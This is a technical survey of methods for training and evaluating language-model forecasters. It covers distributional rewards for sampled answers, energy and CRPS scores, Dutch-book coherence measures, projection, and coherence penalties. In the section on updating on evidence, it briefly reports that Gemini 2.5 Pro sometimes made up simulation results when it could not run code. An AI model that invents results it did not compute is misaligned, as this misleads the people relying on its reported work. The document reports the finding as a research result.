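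Developers can avoid some of the noise when the model gives a chain of conditional answers. Once the model has written its timing forecast, its later words can't change the timing score, so developers can leave that score out of the advantage for those words. The reasoning before both forecasts still needs the total score, because it affects both. Leaving out a reward that the text did affect may hurt performance. In one version of an experiment by Ye and colleagues, the model carried notes from one forecast date to the next, but the reward for a later forecast didn't count toward the notes that had helped produce it. That version did slightly worse than the one without notes, and they suggest the missing reward as a plausible reason.

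A better total score is also weak evidence that a model has learned dependence. In Turtel and colleagues' experiment, the largest gain came from correcting probabilities that were wrong overall, and a joint reward would probably also improve the separate forecasts of date and size first. A more direct check, similar to the earlier shuffling test, is to replace the model's joint forecast with the product of its marginals and see whether the joint log loss on new questions rises.

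## Experiments that reward repeated answers as one distribution

The other way to train a forecast is to have the model answer the same question many times, giving a single answer each time, and score the answers together as an ensemble. Reinforcement learning still needs a reward for each rollout, so developers have to decide how much each answer contributed to the ensemble's score.

### Why separate rewards remove the spread

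The simplest reward scores each answer separately by how close it is to the outcome. Suppose a cut is equally likely to come after 3 months or after 9. A model that answers 3 half the time and 9 half the time has the right distribution, and its expected squared error is 18. A model that always answers 6 has an expected squared error of 9, so training favors always answering 6, even though the cut never comes after 6 months.

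If the model draws its answer X independently of the outcome Y, and Y has mean μ, then

E(X − Y)² = E(X − μ)² + Var(Y).

The first term is zero only if every answer is μ, so any spread in the answers makes the expected reward worse.

Other rewards that score each answer separately have the same problem. A model's expected reward is a weighted average of the expected rewards of its possible answers, so the model does best by always giving the answer with the highest expected reward. That answer is the median under absolute error and the most likely outcome under a reward for exact matches.

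### Distribution-Aware Reward

Park and colleagues developed a reward for the whole group, called Distribution-Aware Reward. It computes the CRPS of all the rollouts as one ensemble, then gives each rollout leave-one-out credit, the amount by which the CRPS would worsen without it:

credit of rollout k = CRPS without rollout k − CRPS of all rollouts.

In their example, the answers are 3, 4 and 8, and the outcome is 5. The CRPS of all three answers together is 0.89, where lower is better. Removing the 3 raises it to 1.00, and removing either the 4 or the 8 raises it to 1.25. A squared-error reward would rank the 8 last because it is farthest from the outcome, but without the 8, every answer would be too low.

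Park and colleagues used the CRPS without the correction for ensemble size. The fair CRPS is 0.33 for all three answers, 0 without the 3 or without the 4, and 1 without the 8, which gives different credits:

| Answer | Squared-error reward | Uncorrected credit | Uncorrected credit minus the group mean | Fair credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | −4 | 0.11 | −0.17 | −0.33 |
| 4 | −1 | 0.36 | +0.08 | −0.33 |
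| 8 | −9 | 0.36 | +0.08 | +0.67 |

To see where the difference comes from, let aₖ be the distance from answer k to the outcome, and gₖ its mean distance to the other answers. With K rollouts, the fair credit is

(gₖ − ḡ)/(K − 2) − (aₖ − ā)/(K − 1),

where ḡ and ā are the group's averages. An answer gains credit by being far from the other answers and loses credit by being far from the outcome. The uncorrected credit, once GRPO has subtracted the group mean, follows the same formula with K − 1 in place of K − 2. It therefore gives too little weight to distance from the other answers: half the proper weight with three rollouts, and 10/11 of it with 12.

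As with small weather ensembles, the missing correction makes the trained distribution too narrow. If the outcomes and the model's answers are both normally distributed, the standard deviation that earns the highest reward is 16% too small with 12 rollouts and 47% too small with four. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the uncorrected CRPS is biased in small groups and prove that leave-one-out credit adds no bias of its own, but their proof doesn't cover subtracting the group mean. Leave-one-out credits computed from the corrected CRPS always sum to zero, so subtracting the mean doesn't change them, and the average update follows the CRPS of the model's underlying distribution.

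Park and colleagues also kept GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Ye and colleagues showed that, when a model states probabilities, this division can change which forecast training favors. When the model samples yes-or-no answers, the division pushes it toward always giving the more likely answer.

Giving every rollout the group's total score doesn't work in ordinary GRPO, because subtracting the mean leaves every advantage at zero. To get around this, Arabi and colleagues split 256 rollouts into four subgroups and compared the subgroups' scores while training a small model to sample from distributions described in the prompt. The typical error on most of the training distributions was the same after training as before. When they instead gave each rollout credit for its own answer, training removed 79% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would have. *Poly-EPO* (2026),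 which trains models to explore different lines of reasoning, gives every answer in a set equal credit. Equal credit can also work on average if the training compares several sets, but it makes an individual answer's effect harder to detect.

### Results on code and molecules

Park and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with 12 rollouts per input. The model predicted a program's running time or memory use from its code, or a molecule's chemical property from a text description of the molecule. They tested accuracy by averaging 32 sampled answers per input. They compared their reward with a squared-error reward and with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to write the correct number.

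| Task and measure | Supervised | Squared-error reward | Distribution-Aware Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Running time of graphics-processor code, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Peak memory of Python programs, rank correlation (higher is better) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Solubility in water, root mean squared error | 0.881 | 0.878 | 0.871 |
| Hydration energy, root mean squared error | 2.755 | 2.561 | 2.360 |
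| Lipophilicity (affinity for fats), root mean squared error | 0.820 | 0.822 | 0.776 |
| Coverage error of 90% intervals, average of all five tasks | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.03 |

All the improvements in accuracy except the one on solubility were statistically significant. The repeated tests drew different random samples from the same trained models, so they don't measure how much the results vary between training runs. A specialized model that uses the three-dimensional shapes of molecules was still more accurate on all three chemical tasks.

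Park and colleagues attribute the improvement in the average answer from scoring the distribution to errors canceling when some answers are too high and others too low. On the running-time task, the rollouts fell on both sides of the true value for 53.6% of inputs when the reward scored the distribution, compared with 37.7% under the squared-error reward. Rewarding variety directly didn't have the same effect. The rank correlation was 0.59 with a bonus for variance added to the squared-error reward, and 0.52 with a bonus for less predictable text.

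The calibration results are encouraging but less direct, because Park and colleagues measured coverage error after rescaling each method's spread. Coverage error is the gap between 90% and the share of true values inside the model's 90% intervals, and measuring it after rescaling doesn't show that the raw samples were calibrated. Distribution-Aware Reward gave the raw samples the best CRPS on four of the five tasks. Supervised fine-tuning did better on the fifth, running times, with a normalized CRPS of 0.307 compared with 0.339. Its samples had a standard deviation of 0.014 milliseconds, compared with 0.005 under Distribution-Aware Reward and 0.001 under the squared-error reward.

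Park and colleagues note that their method does slightly better on running times if they exclude the worst 2% of cases. The full comparison is more informative, because a forecast needs spread precisely for such cases. We would expect this result from a distribution that is too narrow, although the experiment doesn't show how much of the narrowness came from the uncorrected score.

Supervised fine-tuning is also a strong alternative. Its loss is minus the log of the probability the model assigns to the text of the correct answer. If each outcome has one agreed spelling, this loss is a log score for the model's sampled distribution, and it is strictly proper even when the answer is a whole scenario, such as "late and large". Fine-tuning needs no repeated sampling, but it gives no credit for near misses. It is also hard to apply when the model reasons before answering, because the probability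 of an answer is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could lead to it. Reinforcement learning avoids computing that sum by sampling.

These experiments only partly resemble forecasting world events. Each answer was a single number, and each program or molecule had one recorded value, so the uncertainty came mostly from gaps in what the model had learned. An additional synthetic task had random outcomes from a known distribution, often with two peaks, but for that task Park and colleagues reported the accuracy of the average answer, not how closely the samples matched the distribution.

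### Extending the reward to joint answers

If each answer is a scenario with several numbers, the developer can replace the absolute difference with the straight-line distance between scenarios. The CRPS then becomes the energy score, and the formula for fair credit stays the same. Park and colleagues leave answers with several quantities to future work, so this extension is derived but untested.

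In the earlier example, a model answers "early and small" twice, "early and large" once and "late and large" once, and the cut turns out to be late and large. The fair credits are −0.24 for each "early and small", 0 for "early and large" and +0.47 for "late and large". The credit for "early and large" reflects the energy score's partial credit for near misses, since that answer gets the size right.

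For scenarios described in words, a developer can use the Brier score over cells. Arabi and colleagues reward an answer with twice the difference between its target probability and the share of the other rollouts that gave the same answer. A forecaster has no target probabilities, but can use 1 for the scenario that happened and 0 for all others. On average over outcomes, the reward is the same as with the true probabilities. The four answers then receive rewards of −0.67, −0.67, 0 and 2, in the same order as before.

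Arabi and colleagues tested a simple kind of joint answer by asking a small model for pairs of siblings from a list of families. Training removed 35% and 39% of the excess error in two runs when all pairs were equally likely, and 47% when the prompt gave each pair its own probability. So a small model can learn to sample combinations more accurately, at least when it has the right probabilities. In forecasting, it would have to infer them from one outcome per question.

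The energy score penalizes wrong dependence only weakly, which is a bigger problem in training than in evaluation with exact probabilities. Suppose a model samples timing and size independently in a large group of answers, and each answer's reward is its mean distance from the others minus its distance from the outcome. Averaged over possible outcomes, answers in which timing and size match receive 0.088 more than the mean reward, and the others receive 0.088 less. But on any one question, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.52 across answers, mostly because some answers happened to get the timing or size right. Only about 3% of the variance in the reward comes from whether timing and size match.

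Adding the variogram score of order 1 with equal weight raises that share to about 23%. The same credit formula works if the developer adds the variogram term to the distance. For two scenarios x and y, the combined distance is

‖x − y‖ + (|x₁ − x₂| − |y₁ − y₂|)².

An experiment with a different kind of network also suggests that the energy score may add little. *PathFM* (2026) describes a model that generates whole trajectories of several variables. Its developers fine-tuned the same starting model with the fair CRPS at each time step, with and without an added energy score. The energy score changed the model's main metric by 0.00002, with a 95% interval from −0.00079 to 0.00080. Adding the CRPS of each trajectory's mean and maximum made the metric slightly but clearly worse. The model had already learned from trajectories before fine-tuning, so the result is only weak evidence about models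 that start with the wrong dependence.

Joint answers also need more care with units than single numbers do. Park and colleagues used the same settings for milliseconds, bytes and chemical units, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the unit from the reward. But that division can't put days and percentage points on a common scale within one scenario, and without the division, questions with large units would dominate the training batch. Training on joint answers therefore requires the same fixed scales as evaluation.

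### Language models trained on related scores

No published experiment appears to have used the energy score, or any other score for repeated joint answers, to train a language model to forecast world events. But researchers have used such scores to train language models for other purposes.

In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) used a kernel score to train Qwen2.5-1.5B to write code. A frozen copy of the model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called features. The loss is the squared distance between the average features of the model's samples and the features of the real text. Each sample's reward has one term for resembling the real text and another for differing from the other samples. As in a fair score, the second term doesn't compare the sample with itself. The score is strictly proper only if the average features determine the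 whole distribution, which the researchers consider nearly true but don't prove.

Combining this loss with ordinary next-word training produced a model that predicted held-out text better than one trained by supervised fine-tuning, and that solved about as many programming problems as one rewarded only for correct code. The reward for correct code made the model's text distribution worse. However, these samples were only eight tokens long, and training a model to make forecasts after several pages of reasoning would be much harder.

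Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, used the energy score itself. They compressed every four tokens into a list of 128 numbers and trained a language model to generate the next list. At each step, part of the model turned random noise into eight samples of that list, which the researchers scored as a group using the fair energy score. Because the samples are continuous, gradients pass through them as they do in weather networks, so the researchers didn't need to assign credit to each sample.

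Shao and colleagues evaluated the model with a Brier score estimated from pairs of samples. As a reward, the estimate is the number of samples that match the real text, minus 1 if the two samples match each other. The same formula could score two sampled scenarios without anyone writing out a joint table. A single pair gives a very noisy estimate, but the average over many questions is correct.

Other forecasting networks already train on whole outcomes. *Deep Generative Transformers for Probabilistic Time Series and Spatiotemporal Forecasting* (2026) applies the energy score to complete trajectories, and *ESP* (2026) applies it to robot movements. In the robot training, the model generates several movements for each situation, but only one recorded movement is available, much as each forecasting question has only one outcome.

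The weather model WeatherCraft is the closest case to a language model. In *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent each day's weather as tokens, which a transformer predicts much as a language model predicts words. They trained one version on the fair CRPS of two samples, using an approximation that lets gradients pass through the choice of tokens. This improved its probabilistic scores at all lead times.

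They trained another version with GRPO to predict extreme temperatures that last several days. The reward was each trajectory's critical success index, the number of correctly predicted events divided by the number of all events that the model predicted or that occurred. The average index rose by 0.0055. This reward scores each trajectory separately and has no term for spread, so only a penalty for moving away from the original model discourages the samples from becoming too similar.

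### Choosing between sampled and stated forecasts

Computing the group score during training takes almost no time. Park and colleagues' reward took 83 milliseconds of a 208-second training step with 12 rollouts, and 302 milliseconds with 48. GRPO already generates several rollouts, and computing distances between scenarios with ten numbers would add little time. Generating more rollouts would add much more, especially if they are long.

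For single numbers, a few rollouts were enough. The rank correlation on running times was 0.59 with four rollouts, 0.65 with eight, and 0.66 with 12 or 24. Joint answers probably need larger groups, because each combination is rarer than its parts. Arabi and colleagues used 64 rollouts. They show that subtracting the group mean from their reward shifts the best distribution by at most 1/(K − 2), where K is the number of rollouts and the shift is the largest error in the probability of any set of outcomes. That limit is 0.016 with 64 rollouts and 0.10 with 12. Fair leave-one-out credit avoids this shift in groups of three or more.

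Sampling takes much more computation when people use the forecasts. To estimate a probability of 0.1 with a standard error of one percentage point, a user needs 900 answers. In one of Park and colleagues' tests, on solubility, answers averaged 2,584 tokens when the model reasoned first and 7 when it didn't, so the 900 answers would take about 2.3 million tokens with reasoning or 6,300 without. Reasoning made the predictions worse in that test, but questions about world events may require it.

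A model can instead reason once and state several answers. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to list three medical diagnoses with a probability for each. Its responses averaged 510 tokens, compared with 1,378 for three separate answers from a model trained to give one. The list always contained three different diagnoses, while only half of the separate answers were distinct. However, the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a single answer from the other model.

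Errors also tend to build up in long scenarios. In *LLM Flow Processes for Text-Conditioned Regression*, Biggs and Willis (2026) had a language model predict points on a curve one after another, using its own earlier predictions as input. After 96 points, some trajectories had gone badly wrong, and after 256 points, most had. Predicting each point separately avoided the problem and let the predictions run in parallel, but the distributions could be too wide and contained no dependence between points. A scenario with a date and a size is far shorter, but one that covers every month for several countries could have this problem.

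Stated forecasts are easier to audit than sampled answers. A reader can see that a model gave "late and large" a probability of 0.4, check the reasoning behind it and score it once the outcome is known. *GPU Forecasters* (2026) uses stated forecasts in a task much like Park and colleagues' running-time task. Its model gives probabilities for ranges of speed improvement, and its reward combines the CRPS with a bonus for identifying the correct range. With sampled answers, the probability exists only as a frequency, each answer may rest on different reasoning, and the frequencies change with the prompt and the sampling settings. An auditor therefore needs all the answers and the exact settings.

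An important advantage of samples is that they can be used to answer questions nobody thought to ask in advance. The same 100 scenarios give the chance of a late cut, a large cut or both, and these frequencies are always coherent because they are counted from one set. A stated forecast can do this only if it describes the full joint distribution.

Training a model to give either accurate samples or an accurate table of probabilities doesn't guarantee that it will do the other well. Before training, Arabi and colleagues' small model could name distributions that it sampled badly, but when they asked it to list outcomes with probabilities, the lists were about as inaccurate as its samples. A developer who trains a model to sample scenarios and then asks it for a table should therefore score the table separately.

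## Measurements of whether related forecasts fit together

When a model answers related questions in separate conversations, its probabilities may not fit any single joint forecast. Before any of the events resolve, an evaluator can measure how badly the probabilities conflict, because this requires only the probabilities and the logical relationships between the events.

### Guaranteed profit as a distance

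In the earlier example, a model gives a late cut a probability of 0.5 and a cut that is both late and large a probability of 0.6. Suppose each probability is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. A trader can buy a "late" ticket for 0.5 and sell a "late and large" ticket for 0.6, keeping 0.1. If the cut is late and large, the two payments cancel. If it is late and small, the trader collects another 1, and if it is early, neither ticket pays. The trader profits in every case, and a set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book.

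Bruno de Finetti proved that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if they allow no Dutch book, a combination of bets priced at those probabilities that profits in every outcome. If the probabilities all come from one distribution, every such bet has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination can profit in every outcome. For the converse, each possible outcome is represented as a list of ones and zeros, one for each event. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of these lists. If a forecast lies outside that set, a flat surface separates it from the set, and the slopes of the surface give the stakes for a Dutch book.

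The size of the best Dutch book measures the incoherence. Let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 otherwise, and let bᵢ be the stake on event i, negative if the trader sells. The guaranteed profit is

max over b of [min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ)], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly if there aren't too many possible outcomes. The answer also equals the smallest ε for which some coherent forecast lies within ε of every stated probability. In the example, the trader stakes half a ticket on each event and makes 0.05. Moving both probabilities by 0.05, to 0.55, makes them coherent.

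*Dutch Books for Language Models*, by Isaiah Andrews and Suproteem Sarkar, reports a model that gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's next daily return would fall between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 that it would fall between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 that it would fall between −1 and 1. The first two events can't both happen and together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but the sum is only 0.7833. A trader can buy a third of a ticket on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. The payments cancel in every outcome, so the trader keeps 0.011 per unit staked. Raising the first two probabilities and lowering the third by that same amount makes the three coherent.

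A coherence check tests whether the probabilities for joint events agree with those for single events. It does not test whether either set is right, so a coherent forecast can still have the wrong dependence between events, as in the rate-cut table with 0.25 in every cell.

### Early checks on pairs and triples of questions

The linear program has one condition for every possible outcome, so thirty unrelated yes-or-no events need about a billion conditions. Researchers have therefore often checked small groups of questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether forecasts from models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview satisfied ten relations. For example, the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1, and the probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both A and B.

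Their main measure was how much total log loss someone could be certain to save by replacing the model's answers. For an event with a stated probability of p and an opposite with a stated probability of q, this is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

Answers of 0.5 and 0.6 score 0.010 on the log version, while answers of 0.89 and 0.01 score 0.057. Each pair's total is 0.1 away from 1, so the guaranteed betting profit is 0.05 for both. The log version penalizes the second pair more because a small change in a probability near 0 or 1 can change the log loss a lot.

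Models with fewer violations tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, but other checks were only weakly correlated with accuracy. Paleka and colleagues then tried to improve the forecasts by asking a model related questions and adjusting its answers to fit together. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did no better on other checks and were no more accurate.

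### Fifteen models and stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar instead checked every relation within a set of events. They divided the possible values of a stock's next daily return into four ranges, which define 14 events, excluding the impossible event and the certain one. Each model saw the stock's previous 60 daily returns and answered a question about each event in a separate conversation. The researchers repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

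The average guaranteed profit per unit staked ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding to four decimals can account for at most 0.00005. Mistral Small 3.2's profit of 0.199 means that, on average, at least one of the model's 14 probabilities would have to change by about 0.2 to make the set coherent.

The models' Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216. Daily returns are hard to predict, so even a good forecaster has a high loss. If the scaled returns followed a standard normal distribution, a forecaster who knew only that would have an average loss of about 0.205 on these events. The Brier score also averages over all 14 events, while the profit can come from just a few. If three of the 14 forecasts are each 0.2 away from the true probability, the average expected Brier loss rises by only 0.009.

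Models with more coherent forecasts were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Some of the models may have seen the test period in their training data, which could have improved their accuracy. The correlation also doesn't show that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate, and Paleka and colleagues' attempt to do this suggests it might not.

### Joint questions and separate conversations

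Joint questions made the forecasts less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar gave GPT-OSS-120B the past returns of two stocks and asked about the 14 events for each stock, plus the 16 combinations of ranges. Including the combinations raised the guaranteed profit by 0.0024, more than the average profit in the single-stock test. Questions linking several days also raised the guaranteed profit.

Some of this increase is automatic, because a trader with more events to bet on can't do worse. So the researchers also compared sets of eight questions. Each set had the four ranges for one stock and four combinations, but the combinations added up to one of the single ranges only in the "linked" sets. The profit was 0.0010 higher for the linked sets, and 0.0021 higher in a similar test across two days. The model's joint probabilities therefore often didn't add up to its marginals. An evaluator who builds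 a joint table from separate answers has to correct such mismatches before applying a score that is strictly proper for the joint distribution.

Asking all 14 single-stock questions in one prompt reduced GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence to about the level of rounding error. Pairing each event with its opposite also helped, but pairing more loosely related events made the answers less coherent. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, because 95% of the answers were the same all five times. Most of the incoherence was therefore systematic rather than random.

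Irrelevant remarks could raise the profit about tenfold. Two of the most harmful were a user saying they felt optimistic about the stock and a user saying their "gut" put the probability at around 70%. A real news headline about the company also raised the profit. These experiments used only GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers chose partly because early tests suggested it was unusually coherent, so other models may respond differently.

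Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found the same advantage for asking related questions together. They tested three models on 30 groups of related events in politics, economics and technology. When each question had its own conversation, more than half of the groups allowed a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions shared a conversation, only 10% of groups did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. These figures count violations but don't measure their size.

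Asking all the questions together is therefore the easiest way to get coherent answers, but it also makes coherence less informative about the model. A model that can see its earlier answers can choose numbers that add up without improving its judgment of any of the events.

### Updating on new evidence

Forecasts should also fit together over time. Suppose a model says that a cut is late with probability 0.5, and large with probability 0.8 if late and 0.2 if early. If a reliable leak then reveals only that the cut will be large, Bayes' rule gives a late cut a probability of

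(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

A model that answers 0.6 after the leak contradicts its earlier conditional forecasts.

Filbry and colleagues tested such updates in two games. In a version of Twenty Questions, a model asks yes-or-no questions to identify an animal. They calculated the correct update from the model's own estimates of how likely each animal was to produce each answer, so this game tested whether the model's updates were consistent with those estimates. In the other game, a model identifies one of eight fictional protein classes from experimental results, and the prompt contains all the probabilities it needs.

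When they didn't reason before answering, all five models updated poorly in both games. By the end, they gave the right answer at least 30 percentage points less probability than a program that used Bayes' rule and chose its own questions or experiments. Reasoning helped a lot. With it, Gemma 4 31B matched the program in the protein game, and its updates in Twenty Questions were mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

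A harder protein game had no exact formula for the update. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified simulation as the right method, but when it couldn't run code, it sometimes made up the results. Once it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the program. This shows that a model can do the calculation when the prompt supplies the probabilities. Forecasting world events also requires judging how strongly each piece of news should change the forecast, which the protein game didn't test.

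### Projecting forecasts onto the coherent set

Once an evaluator has found incoherent forecasts, the simplest repair is projection, which replaces them with the nearest coherent ones. If f is the original list of probabilities, g is the coherent list with the smallest squared distance from f, and v is the list of ones and zeros for any possible outcome, then

‖g − v‖² ≤ ‖f − v‖² − ‖f − g‖².

Projection therefore can't raise the total squared error over the events it covers, and it lowers the total whenever the original forecasts are incoherent. The proof uses the triangle with corners at f, g and v. The coherent forecasts form a convex set, meaning that the line between any two of them stays inside the set. If the angle at g were less than 90 degrees, moving slightly from g toward v would give a coherent forecast closer to f, which is impossible because g is the closest one. The angle is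 therefore at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem.

The error on some of the events can still rise. For the three stock probabilities, projection gives about 0.411, 0.394 and 0.806. If the return then falls between −1 and 0 standard deviations, the squared errors are:

| Event | Before projection | After projection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.3600 | 0.3468 |
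| Between 0 and 1 | 0.1469 | 0.1556 |
| Between −1 and 1 | 0.0336 | 0.0378 |
| Total | 0.5405 | 0.5401 |

An evaluator who scored only the last of the three events would conclude that projection had made the forecast worse.

Projection can also make an individual forecast worse on average. In an example from Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a model gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The second event implies the first, so its probability can't be higher, and projection moves both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.40 and 0.30, the expected squared error falls by 0.0175 on the second question but rises by 0.0025 on the first, where the original forecast was exactly right. The first forecast gets worse because projection treats both as equally trustworthy, even though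 the second is less accurate.

The guarantee also depends on the score. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win, and a model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.6 and 0.6. The nearest coherent forecast in squared distance is 0, 0.5 and 0.5, which has an infinite log loss if the first candidate wins. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove that under any continuous, strictly proper score, every incoherent forecast has a coherent alternative that scores better in every outcome, but the distance used to find that alternative must match the score. For the log score, this means dividing all three candidates' odds by the same factor, which gives 0.013, 0.4935 and 0.4935. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures incoherence in the same way, as the loss between the stated beliefs and the nearest coherent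 ones.

The probability of A times the probability of B given A must equal the probability of both. Because this rule multiplies two of the stated probabilities, the forecasts that satisfy it form a curved surface. According to *Forecast reconciliation with non-linear constraints* (2025), projecting forecasts onto such a surface doesn't always reduce squared error. Whether it does depends on the curvature, how far the original forecasts lie from the surface, and how far the projected forecasts lie from the likely outcomes.

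### Using the reasons behind the forecasts

Yuan and colleagues trained a model to use the reasoning behind each forecast when deciding which to change. For each question from ForecastBench, a language model wrote questions about related events, such as the opposite event, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, or a series of progressively broader events. GPT-5.1 then searched the web and forecast each question separately. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the forecasts and their reasoning and gave a revised probability for each question.

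The training loss had three parts with about equal weight: the Brier score, a penalty for incoherence, and the squared distance from the original forecasts. The last part makes the loss improper, for the same reason that a penalty for disagreeing with a crowd does. The researchers tested the model on 1,587 later questions, where it lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%) and reduced the three measures of inconsistency by 82% to 90%.

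The table compares this model with simpler methods and with versions of it that lack one component. Every figure is a change from GPT-5.1's original forecasts, so negative numbers are better. The middle column combines violations among forecasts of opposite events and of sets of alternatives, and the last column covers violations among forecasts of progressively broader events.

| Method | Brier score | Totals that should be 1 | Broader events rated less likely |
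| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Without the incoherence penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Without related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| Without the reasons | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Projection | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| GPT-5.1 told to obey the rules | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

Projection removed all the inconsistency but improved accuracy less than a third as much as the trained model did. The theorem didn't guarantee even that improvement, because the Brier score covered only the original questions and projection also changed the answers to the related ones. Telling GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts coherent, without showing it the reasons behind them, made the forecasts perfectly coherent but less accurate.

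Yuan and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is the key to improving both accuracy and coherence. There is strong evidence that it improves accuracy, since removing it eliminated most of the accuracy gain. But there is little sign that coherence itself made the forecasts more accurate. The model was about as accurate without the penalty for incoherence, and when it saw ten forecasts of the same question instead of forecasts of related questions. Both differences could easily be due to chance. Most of the accuracy gain therefore seems to come from training a model on real outcomes to weigh the evidence, while the penalty and the related questions mainly improve coherence.

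### Coherence as a training reward

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. Developers can compute the penalty without knowing outcomes, so they could apply it to questions about 2050 as easily as to questions about next week, and they could generate as many questions as they wanted. If they add the penalty to a proper score, honesty remains optimal for a coherent forecaster.

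Used alone, however, the penalty does not reward accuracy. A model that assigns probability 1 to an early, small cut is perfectly coherent but wrong 60% of the time. Its expected Brier loss over the four cells is 1.20, compared with 0.66 for the true table. Andrews therefore describes such penalties as an aid to training, not a standalone objective.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, shows that penalizing incoherence can make a model less accurate. Dragonevskiy trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model, on facts with known answers and penalized two kinds of Dutch book, one using a statement and its negation and the other using the same statement in two question formats. Adding this penalty to a standard training loss on the facts reduced the typical profit on new negations from 0.331 to 0.003. But accuracy on new facts fell from 86% to 79%, and two of the four runs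 became coherent largely at the expense of accuracy. The model could satisfy the penalty by answering 0.5 to everything, or by giving extreme answers that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

Dragonevskiy then added a Brier score on the statements in the penalty that had known answers, and kept the best version of the model from each run. Accuracy was 85%, slightly above that of models trained without the penalty, and eight of ten runs avoided collapse. The Brier score alone reduced the profit on negations from 0.282 to 0.118, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.0015. For the same statement in two formats, the Brier score alone didn't help, but the combination cut the profit by about two thirds. An outcome score and a coherence penalty can complement each other, at least for a small model answering factual questions. With a larger model of 7 billion parameters, one of four runs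 still collapsed.

Random variation between answers is one reason a strong penalty for inconsistency can push a model toward 0.5. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a model's answers about the event and its opposite average 0.7 and 0.3, each varying independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. The squared gap between their sum and 1 then averages 0.02. A model that always answers 0.5 has no gap, but its total expected Brier loss on the two questions is 0.06 higher. If the squared gap has more than three times the weight of the Brier loss, always answering 0.5 gives the lower expected combined loss.

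The penalty also has no effect on training when a model answers with a complete table whose cells sum to 1, a chain of conditional probabilities or a set of scenarios. These formats are always coherent, so every rollout gets a penalty of zero. The penalty can help only when a model gives related probabilities separately, and developers then have to compare answers from different conversations.

Training on outcomes can improve coherence without a penalty for incoherence. Yuan and colleagues' model removed about half of the violations of totals without such a penalty, though it received the related forecasts together. Andrews notes that Chandak and colleagues' training on forecasting outcomes also reduced violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks, which the training didn't target.

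A coherence penalty is therefore most useful for questions that won't resolve for years, because developers have no outcomes to score yet. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, and Andrews and Sarkar measured incoherence in forecasts of stock returns up to ten years ahead. But a confident, coherent mistake would also go unnoticed longest on these questions. Developers who train on them should include enough questions with known outcomes to detect a model that is becoming more coherent but less accurate.
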